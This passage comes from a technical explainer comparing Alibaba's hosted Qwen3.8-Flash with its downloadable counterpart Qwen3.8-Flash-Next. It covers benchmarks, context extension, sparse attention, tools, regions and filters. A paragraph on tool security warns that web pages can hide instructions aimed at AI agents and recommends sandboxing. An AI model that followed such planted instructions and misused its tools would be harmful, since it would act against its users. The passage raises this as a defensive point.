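| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | −10 | −4 |

AA-Omniscience adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a negative score means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was weak on this test and in physics, which is consistent with Qwen's own table, where the model scored below Claude Opus 4.6 only on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis ran that exam independently and reported a score two points higher than Qwen's 35.9, so Qwen does not seem to have inflated its result, at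 least on this test.

Artificial Analysis does not say what reasoning effort it used, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. Reasoning was certainly on, because the model wrote an average of 72,000 reasoning tokens per task. Qwen's default is the highest level, xhigh.

The provider is also uncertain. The listed context window of 256,000 tokens fits the downloadable weights better than the service, which defaults to one million. The listed input price of $0.15 per million tokens matches that of FlexAI, the only host of the weights in the LLM Reference directory. But the two sites give different prices for cached input (text the provider has already processed), so the match is weak evidence.

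Arena, which ranks models by how they perform for real users, was less favourable. It placed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next seventh among open models and 24th overall after more than 8,700 sessions, according to *Dive into the Agent Arena leaderboard for more information* and two accompanying posts from the end of August 2026. The model's overall score was a "net improvement" of 2.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at high reasoning effort, ranked sixth among open models with 3%.

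The model scored +12.3% for confirmed success and +2.9% for recovering from failed commands. It did worse on users' praise and complaints (−1.6%) and on how well users could steer it (−1.1%). Arena reported no problem on a fifth measure, tool hallucination. If that counts as zero, the five average 2.5%, so the ranking seems to give them roughly equal weight. The model often finished the job but was less pleasant to work with, which automatically scored tests would miss. Arena didn't name the provider or state Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's reasoning effort.

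Evaluators can test a hosted Qwen model separately from its downloadable counterpart. The research institute Epoch AI did so with the previous generation, listing "Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)" as a model with closed weights. A similar entry for Qwen3.8-Flash would be the first direct evidence of how well the service performs.

### How identical weights can get different scores

A clear difference between the two products' scores would not prove that their parameters differ, because the harness alone can change a result. The harness determines which instructions the model receives, which commands it can run, and how much of its earlier work stays in context. Qwen ran DeepSWE with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and with mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored higher with mini-SWE-agent. Some harnesses also prevent shortcuts. On NL2Repo-Bench, Qwen blocked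 commands that would have let the model download the project it was supposed to write.

Reasoning effort can affect scores more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis found that the same Qwen3.8-27B weights scored 34 on the Intelligence Index at the highest effort, 28 at medium, 26 at low and 22 with reasoning off. That 12-point range is twice the gap between the published scores of Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A host that limits the length of answers to save money could similarly lower scores by cutting off the model's reasoning. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final answer.

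Sampling settings also affect scores. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off; a higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. It also suggests a penalty on repeated tokens when reasoning is off, but warns that a high penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

Many people who download the model run a quantized copy, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Unsloth offers versions from 16 bits down to one. Qwen describes its own eight-bit version's results as "nearly identical" to the original's. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ* reports a small test of a four-bit copy. Its maker, yobo2u, ran 148 test cases on both the copy and a baseline and found none that only the baseline passed. That is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional damage. If quantization broke 2% of cases, a sample of 148 would still miss the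 problem about one time in twenty.

Willison's pelican drawings came from smaller copies labelled one-bit and two-bit, so they are weak evidence of how the original weights or the service would perform.

Test results also differ with the serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, because these programs round numbers differently and may contain errors, especially when a model's design is new. Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was days old when SemiAnalysis first measured its speed, with eight-bit weights on one generation of Nvidia chips and four-bit weights on the next.

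The service's longer default context window could also affect its scores. Users can extend the download's window with YaRN, which stretches the way a model encodes the position of each token. Qwen warns that the common open-source versions of YaRN apply the same stretch to every input, which may reduce quality on shorter texts. If Alibaba uses a similar method, the service could do slightly worse than the download on ordinary tests, even if the two have the same parameters.

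A fair comparison would therefore give both products the same tasks with the same harness, reasoning effort and sampling settings, and use an unquantized copy of the weights. It would also need many tasks. Suppose both models solve 60% of 500 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much chance affects each score, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3.1 points, so a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the results task by task, as yobo2u did, would reduce the noise. An evaluator could learn more from the probabilities each model assigns to possible next tokens, if Alibaba's API provides them. Identical weights should give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences.

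### Comparable models by December 2026

The rival models in Qwen's table date from August or earlier, and Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen4. On 4 December 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* reported the release of a smaller downloadable model with the new architecture. It has 35 billion parameters plus an n-gram table, with about 3 billion active parameters, half as many as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and accepts more than one million tokens without adjustment. TechNode gave no test scores, so its report does not show whether the new model is better at the tasks in Qwen's August table.

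Changes to the Intelligence Index make it hard to compare August's scores with December's. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420*, but 34 on version 4.3, which has harder tests. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score probably fell similarly. The model directory LLMBase lists it at 55.8, apparently on the older scale, compared with 40 on version 4.3.

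Version 5 replaced several of the tests again. Qwen3.8-Max was Alibaba's largest model in August. By the start of December, a September update of it had scored 34 on version 5, well below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. Artificial Analysis also found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closer match for Qwen's Flash models than Max is, scored between 22 and 31 depending on reasoning effort.

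In August, DeepLearning.AI gave the original Qwen3.8-Max an index score of 58, about two points above LLMBase's figure for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If Flash-Next is still just behind Max, it would score in the low thirties on version 5, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash's best score. This estimate is rough, because the September update may have changed Qwen3.8-Max and the new tests may suit one model better than the other. It suggests Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is still competitive with other inexpensive models but no longer close to the leading ones.

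## The context window: 262,144 tokens or one million

Qwen3.8-Flash accepts one million tokens by default, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs YaRN to go beyond 262,144. The input, reasoning and answer share the window, and Alibaba Cloud sets further limits on its service within that total.

| Limit for Qwen3.8-Flash | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 1,000,000 |
| Input, with reasoning off | 991,808 |
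| Input, with reasoning on | 983,616 |
| Reasoning | 262,144 |
| Answer | 131,072 |

A request cannot reach all of these limits together. A customer who sends the longest permitted input leaves only 8,192 tokens for the answer, or 16,384 for reasoning and answer combined. Leaving room for the longest reasoning and the longest answer reduces the input to about 607,000 tokens:

1,000,000 − 262,144 − 131,072 = 606,784

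Resellers can set tighter limits. The cloud company Vercel caps output at 128,000 tokens, including reasoning, according to its page *Qwen 3.8 Flash*.

Qwen recommends the same allowances for reasoning and answers to people who run the downloadable model. Together they come to 393,216 tokens, which is more than the native window holds, so Qwen's model card recommends them "within the 1M context length". A user who wants room for both in full needs the extended window even for a short question.

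Agents fill a context window quickly. By default, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its reasoning from every earlier turn in the context, which Qwen considers helpful for long tasks, though users can turn this off. Artificial Analysis measured 72,000 reasoning tokens per task, and at that rate four tasks in one conversation would overflow the native window. Video can also take up most of the window, since the setting Qwen recommends for hour-long videos allows 224,000 tokens or slightly more, about seven-eighths of the native limit.

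### Stretching the window with YaRN

The native limit of 262,144 tokens matches the length of the texts in the last part of pre-training, which were 256K tokens long (K here means 1,024). Beyond that length, the main difficulty is how the model represents position.

The attention layers use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each token's query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. When a layer compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on the distance between the two tokens. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 64 of the 256 numbers in each attention head rotate, as 32 pairs. Each pair turns at its own speed. The fastest turns about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest, with the settings in Qwen's configuration file, takes about 38 million tokens to complete a full circle.

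Within 262,144 tokens, the fast pairs pass through every angle many times, but the slowest pair turns only about 2.5 degrees. At token 1,000,000 it would reach 9.5 degrees, an angle that never came up in training, and attention tends to become unreliable at unfamiliar angles.

YaRN divides the positions of the slow pairs by a fixed factor. With the factor of 4 that Qwen recommends for one million tokens, the slow pairs rotate as far at token 1,000,000 as they otherwise would at token 250,000, which is within the trained range. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, because they distinguish neighbouring tokens, and adjusts the pairs in between by intermediate amounts. It also sharpens attention slightly to compensate for spreading it over more tokens.

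A factor of 4 gives 4 × 262,144 = 1,048,576 positions, which Qwen rounds down to one million. A developer obtained the same figure for the sibling model Qwen3.8-27B in *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark*. Turning on YaRN requires no retraining, just a few changed lines in the configuration file or an extra option when starting the server. Qwen's model card gives the commands for the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed.

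YaRN can harm performance on short texts because these programs use its static form, which applies the same factor to every request. With a factor of 4, the slow pairs of two tokens 4,000 positions apart differ by the angle that corresponded to 1,000 positions in training, even in a text of only 5,000 tokens. Qwen gives no measurement of any loss in quality. It advises users to turn YaRN on only when they need it and to choose the smallest sufficient factor, such as 2 for texts of about 524,288 tokens. The developer with the DGX Spark takes a similar approach, keeping 262,144 tokens as the default and making the million-token window optional.

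### How the service reaches one million

Alibaba's documentation says the service "natively supports a million-token context window". The launch notice relayed by Yicai described extending the window with YaRN, but that description applied to the downloadable weights rather than the service.

Alibaba has not disclosed how the service reaches one million tokens. "Natively" could mean that Alibaba trained the model further on longer texts. It could also mean only that Alibaba runs YaRN on its own servers, so customers have nothing to configure.

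YaRN seems more likely. Alibaba released the service within about a day of the weights and says it is based on them, and Qwen has used YaRN before. Qwen3-Next, the 2025 preview model, had the same native window, and Qwen validated it up to one million tokens with YaRN, according to SGLang's *Qwen3 Next*.

Static YaRN would put customers' short prompts at risk, unless Alibaba sends long requests to separate machines.

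### How Qwen Sparse Attention works

A longer window is useful only if the model can process the text with a reasonable amount of compute. In 36 of the 48 layers, Gated DeltaNet keeps the compute per token constant. The other 12 use Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), which uses a low-compute search to select a small part of the earlier text, then applies ordinary attention to that part.

For each new token, an attention layer goes through these steps:

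1. A small network called the indexer computes a key of 128 numbers for every token. It averages the keys in each block of four consecutive tokens to get one key per block.
2. The indexer computes four queries from the current token and uses them to score every complete block of earlier text.
3. It keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer.
4. It expands these blocks into their 2,048 tokens and adds up to three tokens from the unfinished block at the end of the text.
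5. The layer runs ordinary attention over the selected tokens, at most 2,051 of them, with their original keys and values.

The layer therefore uses the averaged keys only to find text. As LMSYS notes, attention uses the uncompressed record of each selected token, so averaging does not blur the content the layer retrieves. But averaging can still make the layer miss a relevant token that shares a block with three irrelevant ones.

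The score of block *b* for token *i* adds up the results from the indexer's four queries:

I(i, b) = ReLU(q₁·k_b) + ReLU(q₂·k_b) + ReLU(q₃·k_b) + ReLU(q₄·k_b)

Each dot product measures how well a query matches the block's key, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. If one block gets 3, −1, 2 and 0 from the four queries and another gets 1 from each, a plain sum gives both blocks 4. With ReLU, the first block scores 5 and ranks higher, because a poor match with one query no longer cancels a good match with another.

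In the first step, the indexer averages the four keys before it applies the position rotation, and then gives the whole block the position of its first token. Rotating first would turn the four keys by different amounts, so they would partly cancel in the average.

DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention, which QSA builds on, scores every token separately. For a text of *n* tokens, that takes on the order of *n*² comparisons. QSA scores blocks of *r* tokens instead, so there are *n*/*r* keys and on the order of *n*²/*r* comparisons. Qwen chose *r* = 4, which cuts the indexing work to a quarter.

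At the millionth token, full attention would read a million earlier positions in each layer. In a QSA layer, an indexer instead scores 250,000 blocks, and attention reads about 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of the text. The totals below are for one layer and a prompt of one million tokens. The counts for full attention and the indexer are halved because each token attends only to earlier text.

| Work on a one-million-token prompt | Full attention | Token-by-token search | QSA |
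|---|---|---|---|
| Search scores | none | 500 billion | 125 billion |
| Token pairs in the attention itself | 500 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |

Search scores take much less compute than full attention, because the indexer has four small query heads while the main attention has 24 larger ones. Each of the 12 layers makes its own selection, so together they can attend to up to 24,576 different tokens for each new token, about 2.5% of a million-token text. The remaining tokens affect the output only through the compressed memory of the GDN layers and through what earlier layers have already carried forward.

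SemiAnalysis says that attention compute stops growing once a text exceeds the 2,048-token budget. This applies only to the attention step, because the indexer still searches the whole text. Doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of search scores, and LMSYS finds that the indexer accounts for most of a QSA layer's compute beyond a few thousand tokens. On texts shorter than the budget, QSA selects everything and saves no compute.

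### Teaching the indexer what to select

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* explains that Qwen first trained the model with full attention, then introduced QSA in two stages late in pre-training.

In the first stage, the team froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer to imitate full attention. For each token, full attention assigns a weight to every earlier token. The team added these weights across all heads, took the largest weight in each block of four, and rescaled the results to sum to one. The indexer's training loss was the difference between this target distribution â and its own scores, averaged over the tokens:

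loss = average of KL(â ‖ softmax(I))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Taking the largest weight in a block, instead of the average, prevents three unimportant tokens from hiding an important one. This short stage ran for 1,000 steps of eight 256K-token sequences each, or about 2 billion tokens in total.

In the second stage, the team trained the model and the indexer together for 8,000 steps on about 200 billion tokens, with the model using the indexer's selections. Most of the extra training went into this stage because, in smaller experiments, switching to sparse attention straight after the first stage clearly lowered performance even with a good indexer, and joint training restored it. By the end, the model's loss differed from a full-attention version's by only about 0.0001.

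The team also compared QSA with another way to reduce indexing computation, which reuses one layer's selection in the next attention layer. In a model with 35 billion parameters, QSA matched full attention on long-text tests with a quarter of the indexing computation. Reusing selections still required half the computation and scored lower. Three GDN layers separate each attention layer from the next in this design, so one attention layer's selection is poorly suited to the next.

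QSA did not harm performance on short texts. On eight general benchmarks, the version with QSA averaged 76.8 and the version with full attention averaged 75.9.

### Memory for a long conversation

To avoid recomputing earlier text for every new token, the model stores the keys and values of its attention layers in a cache. Each layer has two key-value heads of 256 numbers, and at 16 bits each number takes two bytes. One token therefore needs

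2 (key and value) × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes per layer

The 12 attention layers together need 24,576 bytes, or 24 KB, per token. The indexer's block keys add 768 bytes, about 3%. A user on the model's Hugging Face discussion page reached the same total from the configuration file and counted 64 KB per token for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Tokens in the conversation | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, keys and values | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, index | Qwen3.8-27B, keys and values |
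|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 6.4 GB | 0.2 GB | 17.2 GB |
| 524,288 | 12.9 GB | 0.4 GB | 34.4 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 24.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 65.5 GB |

QSA does not shrink this cache. A block that is irrelevant to one token may be among the top 512 for the next, so the software has to keep them all. The memory saving comes from the GDN layers, whose fixed-size memories take up about 57 megabytes in total at 16 bits. With attention in all 48 layers, a million tokens would need about 98 GB. Storing the cache in eight bits would halve the figures in the table.

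The cache takes up memory in addition to the weights, and each simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, except for any text the conversations share. LMSYS found room for 1.84 million tokens of cache on a server with four Nvidia H200 chips. Moving the n-gram table to ordinary computer memory raised that to 3.28 million, enough for three full-length conversations instead of one. Alibaba handles this memory for users of the managed service.

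### Kernel speed and waiting time

The Qwen team reports that, at one million tokens, QSA processes the prompt (prefill) 7.6 times as fast as full attention and generates output (decode) 4.9 times as fast. Both figures include the time the indexer takes. The advantage starts at about 64K tokens and grows with context length.

These are kernel measurements, which means the team timed only the programs that carry out attention on the chip. The experts, the GDN layers and the rest of the model take as long as before. If attention accounted for half of the prefill time, for example, making it 7.6 times faster would speed up the whole model by a factor of only 1.8:

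1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 7.6) ≈ 1.8

Decoding also speeds up by much less than the reduction in data would suggest. For each new token at a context of one million, QSA reads about 0.8 GB of index and selected text, compared with 24.6 GB for full attention. That is a thirtyfold reduction, but the measured decode speedup is less than fivefold. SemiAnalysis has found the same gap in other sparse models and attributes it to the work of building the index and to scattered memory access, which chips handle less efficiently than one continuous read.

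In a post about running the model on its GB300 systems, Nvidia cites another Alibaba test that is closer to real use. With a context of one million tokens, 90% of which the server had already processed, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handled prompts at 8.6 times the rate of Qwen3.7-Plus. This figure covers the whole serving system, but it compares two different models. Qwen3.7-Plus uses almost three times as many parameters for each token, so QSA accounts for only part of the difference.

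Waiting times measured outside Alibaba are for shorter prompts. Running a four-bit copy on four Nvidia A800 chips, yobo2u waited 3.4 seconds for the first token of output with a 32K prompt, 6.9 seconds at 64K and 14.6 seconds at 131K. The wait slightly more than doubled each time the prompt doubled, so the quadratic search was still a small part of the total at these lengths. Its share would be larger at one million tokens.

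### Retrieval beyond the native window

The best published evidence on whether the longer window is useful comes from two tests in the Qwen team's technical report, RULER and MRCR. RULER consists of artificial tasks, such as finding facts hidden in a long text. MRCR uses a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, such as for poems on the same subject, and the model must reproduce one particular answer. The team used the version with eight such answers, or "needles".

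| Test and length | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128K to 256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K to 512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512K to 1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

On RULER, the model still scores 93.00 on texts of 512K to one million tokens. On MRCR, it scores 93.00 at the native limit, but only 40.53 at twice that length and 26.44 at one million tokens. Choosing at random among the eight answers would be right 12.5% of the time.

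Full attention does even worse than QSA beyond 256K, so QSA is not the cause of the collapse. The Qwen team concludes that QSA reduces the computation needed for long texts without sacrificing performance. That is fair as a comparison with full attention, but the scores are much weaker evidence that the model works as well at one million tokens as at 262,144.

The results most likely differ because the tests depend on position to different degrees. A hidden fact usually differs from the text around it, so a model can find it by content alone. The eight answers in MRCR resemble one another, and the model has to work out which came third or sixth. That requires reliable information about order over long distances, where the model has had no training. QSA may do better than full attention at these lengths because each layer attends to about 2,000 tokens instead of a million, though the team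 did not test this explanation.

The extended window should therefore work fairly well for finding a distinctive clause or name in a large archive. It is riskier for comparing many versions of a contract or following a program through hundreds of similar edits. Splitting such work into pieces under 262,144 tokens keeps it in the range where the model scored above 90 on both tests.

Other published results provide little evidence about performance on longer texts. Qwen ran its main programming tests, including SWE-bench Pro, with a 256K window. In Nvidia's own test, the eight-bit weights scored 71.9 on the long-document benchmark AA-LCR, according to *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*.

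Some users report trouble even within the native window. One person on the Hugging Face page called a four-bit copy "terrible" after 150,000 tokens and relayed a claim that raising QSA's 2,048-token budget in SGLang had stopped another user's hallucinations. These reports contrast sharply with Qwen's scores at 128K and 256K. Quantization or a fault in new serving software could explain the difference, and a single complaint is weak evidence against the original weights.

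The Qwen team does not explain how it extended the window for the tests beyond 256K, or whether it tested the model before or after post-training. No one appears to have published RULER or MRCR scores for Qwen3.8-Flash. If the model scored near 40 on the eight-needle test at 512K through Alibaba's API, that would suggest the service runs the same weights with an extended window. A score near 90 would be strong evidence that Alibaba trained the model further on long texts.

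## Built-in tools and the other features of the managed service

A language model only produces text, so another program has to search the web or run a calculation and return the result. Both products can request such programs, called tools, but they differ in who runs and secures the tools.

### One question through both products

Alibaba's documentation gives the example of a user who asks a developer's app about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The answer is too recent to be in the model's training data.

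To use built-in search, the developer adds an entry called `web_search` to the request. Qwen3.8-Flash then decides whether to search. If it does, Alibaba's servers turn the question into search terms, query a search engine and add the retrieved text to the prompt. The model can search again before it answers. The developer sends one request and gets an answer with links to the sources. The retrieved text also counts as input. In Alibaba Cloud's *联网搜索*, the Chinese guide to web search, a question about Hangzhou's weather grows from 10 input tokens to 1,953.

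Function calling takes at least two requests. Alibaba Cloud's *Create a response* describes the exchange:

1. The developer sends the question with a description of a function, such as `get_weather`, and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model replies with the function's name, the input "Hangzhou" and an identifier for the call.
3. The developer's program looks up the weather and sends the result back with the same identifier.
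4. The model uses the result to write its answer.

With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same exchange happens on the operator's own server. The model writes its tool request as marked-up text, which a parser in the serving program converts into a structured call. For the sibling model Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen gives commands that turn on such a parser in vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed.

| | Qwen3.8-Flash, built-in search | Qwen3.8-Flash, function calling | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, function calling |
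|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally chooses the tool | The model | The model | The model |
| Who runs it | Alibaba | The developer | The operator |
| Who pays for the search | The customer, through a fee to Alibaba | The developer | The operator |
| Who sees the full question | Alibaba | Alibaba and the developer | The operator |
| What the search provider sees | Terms that Alibaba has rewritten | The inputs the model chose | The inputs the model chose |

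When a developer uses function calling on the managed service, Alibaba still receives the results, because they become part of the next prompt. But function calling keeps the developer's database passwords and other credentials off Alibaba's machines.

Anyone who runs the downloaded model also has to secure its tools. Code written by the model can delete files or send data elsewhere, so it should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. A web page can contain hidden instructions aimed at an AI agent, and an agent that follows them could misuse any other tool it has. Developers who use function calling with the paid service face the same risks. Alibaba isolates the code only for its built-in tools, and a web page can still mislead the model when it uses them.

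### The tools Alibaba supplies

Alibaba offers the most tools through its Responses API, which follows a format designed by OpenAI. EmpirioLabs, which resells Qwen3.8-Flash, lists five tools for the model.

| Tool | What it does | Requirement | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finds current information | None | 4 yuan per 1,000 searches; 73.39 yuan in Singapore |
| Web extractor | Reads the content of a web page | Web search and reasoning switched on | Free for a limited time |
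| Code interpreter | Runs Python code in a sandbox | Reasoning switched on | No extra charge at EmpirioLabs |
| Image search by text | Finds images that match a description | None | $0.02 per call at EmpirioLabs |
| Image search by image | Finds images similar to one supplied | An image in the request | $0.02 per call at EmpirioLabs |

The Responses API has two more tools, which EmpirioLabs does not list for Qwen3.8-Flash. File search searches a knowledge base that the customer sets up. The other tool connects the model to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen3.8-Flash among the models that fully support the Responses API, so both tools probably work with it.

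These tools are part of Alibaba's platform, not the model's parameters. Alibaba also sells hosted versions of two other open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, with built-in tools. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is not on the list of supported models, so a customer choosing between the two Flash models has to use Qwen3.8-Flash to get Alibaba's tools.

Alibaba Cloud's guide *网页抓取* recommends the Max and Plus models and the open-weight Qwen3.8 series for the web extractor. It puts Qwen3.8-Flash in a second group that works less well. That is surprising, since Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat Qwen3.8-27B in Qwen's own tests of tool use. The second group also contains every earlier Flash model from Qwen3.5 onwards, so Alibaba may have sorted the models by product line without testing each one.

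According to Alibaba Cloud's *Code Interpreter*, the model plans a solution, writes Python code, reads the result and either writes more code or answers. The sandbox makes the calculation reliable, but the model can still make mistakes in the text around it. In one of the guide's examples, Qwen3.7-Plus uses the tool to calculate 123 to the power of 21 correctly, then gives the number's length as 43 digits instead of 44.

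### Four ways to switch on search

Customers can call web search through four interfaces, and the choice affects how thoroughly the model searches. Through the Responses API, Qwen3.8-Flash can search in several rounds and open pages between them. Chat Completions (an older OpenAI format) and DashScope (Alibaba's own) offer only two simpler strategies: "turbo", the default, and "max", which may consult several search engines but takes longer. In Beijing, turbo costs 3 yuan per 1,000 searches and max costs 4 yuan.

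The fourth interface follows Anthropic's format and is meant for programs such as Claude Code, where search works without any setup. Developers who call it from their own code must include a line identifying the client as Claude Code's command-line program. Alibaba Cloud warns that search will not work otherwise.

Search is much more expensive in Singapore than elsewhere. One search there costs as much as about 67,000 input tokens, compared with 5,000 in Beijing. An agent that searches ten times per task in Singapore would add about 0.73 yuan to the cost of each task. EmpirioLabs, which uses the Singapore region, charges $0.02 per search, roughly twice Alibaba's fee.

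A search can also fail without an error message. Alibaba limits each account to 15 searches per second across all its models and keys. Above that limit, the service skips the search and the model answers anyway, possibly from outdated training data. Developers can detect this by checking whether the response contains search results. The usage counter is less reliable because it includes searches that were triggered but never ran. Alibaba bills only for searches that return results.

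Alibaba Cloud also says it is still improving how the system decides whether a question in English needs a search, and recommends asking in Chinese or forcing a search. DashScope and Chat Completions have a setting to force a search. The Responses API does not, but developers can require a tool call if the request offers only one tool.

The Responses API also limits input to about 80% of the context window, or about 800,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-Flash, to leave room for tools and reasoning. The service cuts off any excess without reporting an error, so a developer who sends a 900,000-token archive could get an answer based on only part of it.

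### Regional limits

The available features also depend on the region the customer connects to. Alibaba Cloud's model page lists web search for Qwen3.8-Flash only in Beijing and Singapore, and batch processing only in Beijing. Each region offers one or more deployment scopes, which determine where the model runs.

| Region | Deployment scopes | Web search on the model page | Web search in the newer guide | Batch processing |
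|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Beijing only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | International | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frankfurt | EU, Global | No | Global scope only | No |
| Tokyo | Global | No | Yes | No |
| Virginia | US, Global | No | Yes | No |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong, Global | No | Global scope only | No |

The model page dates from early November 2026 and the web search guide from two weeks later. At the end of August, an earlier version of the guide too listed search for the model only in Beijing and Singapore, so Alibaba seems to have added the other regions during the autumn without updating the model page. Customers in those regions should test search before relying on it.

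Even the newer guide does not list search as available with Frankfurt's EU scope. A European company that must keep the model's computation in the EU would need to supply its own search tool through function calling, which works in every region.

Batch processing lets customers submit many requests at once and collect the answers later. Alibaba Cloud charges half price for it, and the platform's rate limits for live requests do not apply. It suits jobs such as labelling a million product descriptions, where nobody is waiting for each answer.

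For live requests, most regions allow 30,000 requests and 5 million tokens per minute, and the US scope allows half as much. With long prompts, the token limit matters far more than the request limit, since five prompts of a million tokens would use up a minute's allowance. In Beijing and Singapore, the token limit rises with the customer's monthly spending. Searches are limited to 15 per second, or 900 per minute, which is enough for only 3% of 30,000 requests if each one searches once.

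### What open software offers instead

Someone who downloads Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can reproduce many of the service's features with free software.

**API formats.** The service is compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so customers can often switch to it by changing an address, a key and a model name. The compatibility is incomplete, as Alibaba's Responses API ignores any OpenAI setting that Alibaba has not documented and cannot run requests in the background. Each key works in only one region, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Base URL总览*. vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed also provide OpenAI-compatible APIs, so the same app can often use both the service and a private server running one of them.

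**Caching.** An agent resends most of its conversation at every step, so caching the earlier text saves customers money. Alibaba offers implicit and explicit caching, and customers pay extra to create an explicit cache. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists separate rates for both. The Responses API can also cache a whole conversation if the developer turns this on. vLLM and SGLang can also reuse work on text that several requests share, which is free but takes up memory.

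**Structured output** makes the model answer in JSON, a format that programs can read, so that every invoice, for example, produces the same fields. Both vLLM and SGLang can enforce a JSON schema by blocking tokens that would break it, but the values in the fields can still be wrong.

**Agents.** Qwen Code, an open-source command-line agent, gives the model a ready-made harness for programming work, so operators don't have to build their own. It helps people understand large codebases and automate routine tasks. Operators still decide which files and commands it can access.

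Web search is harder to replace. Free software can connect the model to a search engine, but the operator still needs a search provider, which usually charges a fee, and a way to extract text from pages. Running the model privately removes Alibaba's rate limits, though the hardware still limits throughput. In its model card, Qwen recommends using the model through an API for easier integration.

Resellers may remove features that Alibaba offers. Alibaba lets developers combine built-in tools with their own functions in one request, but the reseller EmpirioLabs switches off the built-in tools if a request contains the developer's functions, a required output format or a video.

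### Fine-tuning and fixed versions

Alibaba does not offer fine-tuning for Qwen3.8-Flash in any region. Customers can change its behaviour only through instructions, examples and tools. Alibaba itself trained the model further for QwenWork, so the restriction is a product decision rather than a technical limit.

People who download the weights can retrain them, subject to the licence. Qwen suggests Unsloth, Swift and Llama-Factory for its open models. These support supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, and methods that reward better answers. A hospital could, for example, train the model to write discharge letters in its own style without sending the letters to Alibaba. Training needs more memory than the 360 gigabytes the weights take up at full precision, but training only a small set of added parameters reduces the requirement.

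Retraining can also damage abilities that the new examples don't cover, so the operator has to retest the modified model, including its tool calls and refusals.

Downloaded weights do not change unless the operator changes them. A researcher can keep the August 2026 files and repeat an experiment years later, although updates to the serving software may slightly alter the results. On the paid service, Alibaba Cloud lists dated versions of earlier Flash models, such as `qwen3.7-flash-2026-07-15`, which customers can select by name, but it lists Qwen3.8-Flash only under the undated name `qwen3.8-flash`. If Alibaba updates the model behind that name, customers apparently cannot stay on the August version.

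Between late August and mid-November 2026, Alibaba removed Qwen3-Max, QwQ-Plus and Qwen-Turbo from its list of models that support web search. It may not have withdrawn the models themselves, but an app that depended on their built-in search would have needed changes within three months.

Customers may be able to detect a silent update. EmpirioLabs can return the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, with up to five alternatives for each. A developer could record these for a fixed set of prompts, with reasoning off, and repeat the test every month. The results could also be compared directly with those from the published weights.

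### Filters and responsibility for safeguards

Alibaba checks content on its service separately from the model. When a web search finds restricted material, the service may stop the request and return a `DataInspectionFailed` error with a message that it cannot answer. The outcome depends on which pages the search finds, so the same question may succeed one day and fail another. Alibaba Cloud recommends repeating the question with search off to check whether the search results caused the block.

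This filter protects customers from some harmful or illegal material, but they do not control its rules. A news researcher asking about a politically sensitive event could get an error instead of an answer that the model would otherwise have given. Developers need to handle this error, for example by retrying without search.

The filter does not come with the downloaded weights. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has whatever tendency to refuse harmful requests it learned in post-training, which further training can weaken, even by accident. The operator, such as a company running a public chatbot, has to decide whether to screen prompts and answers, who may use the model and what to record in case of abuse. Alibaba does part of this work for users of the managed service.

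After someone discovers a safety problem, Alibaba can change Qwen3.8-Flash's filters or replace the model for every customer at once. It can publish corrected weights for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but it cannot make anyone install them or recall the copies people already have.

### Where prompts go and who keeps them

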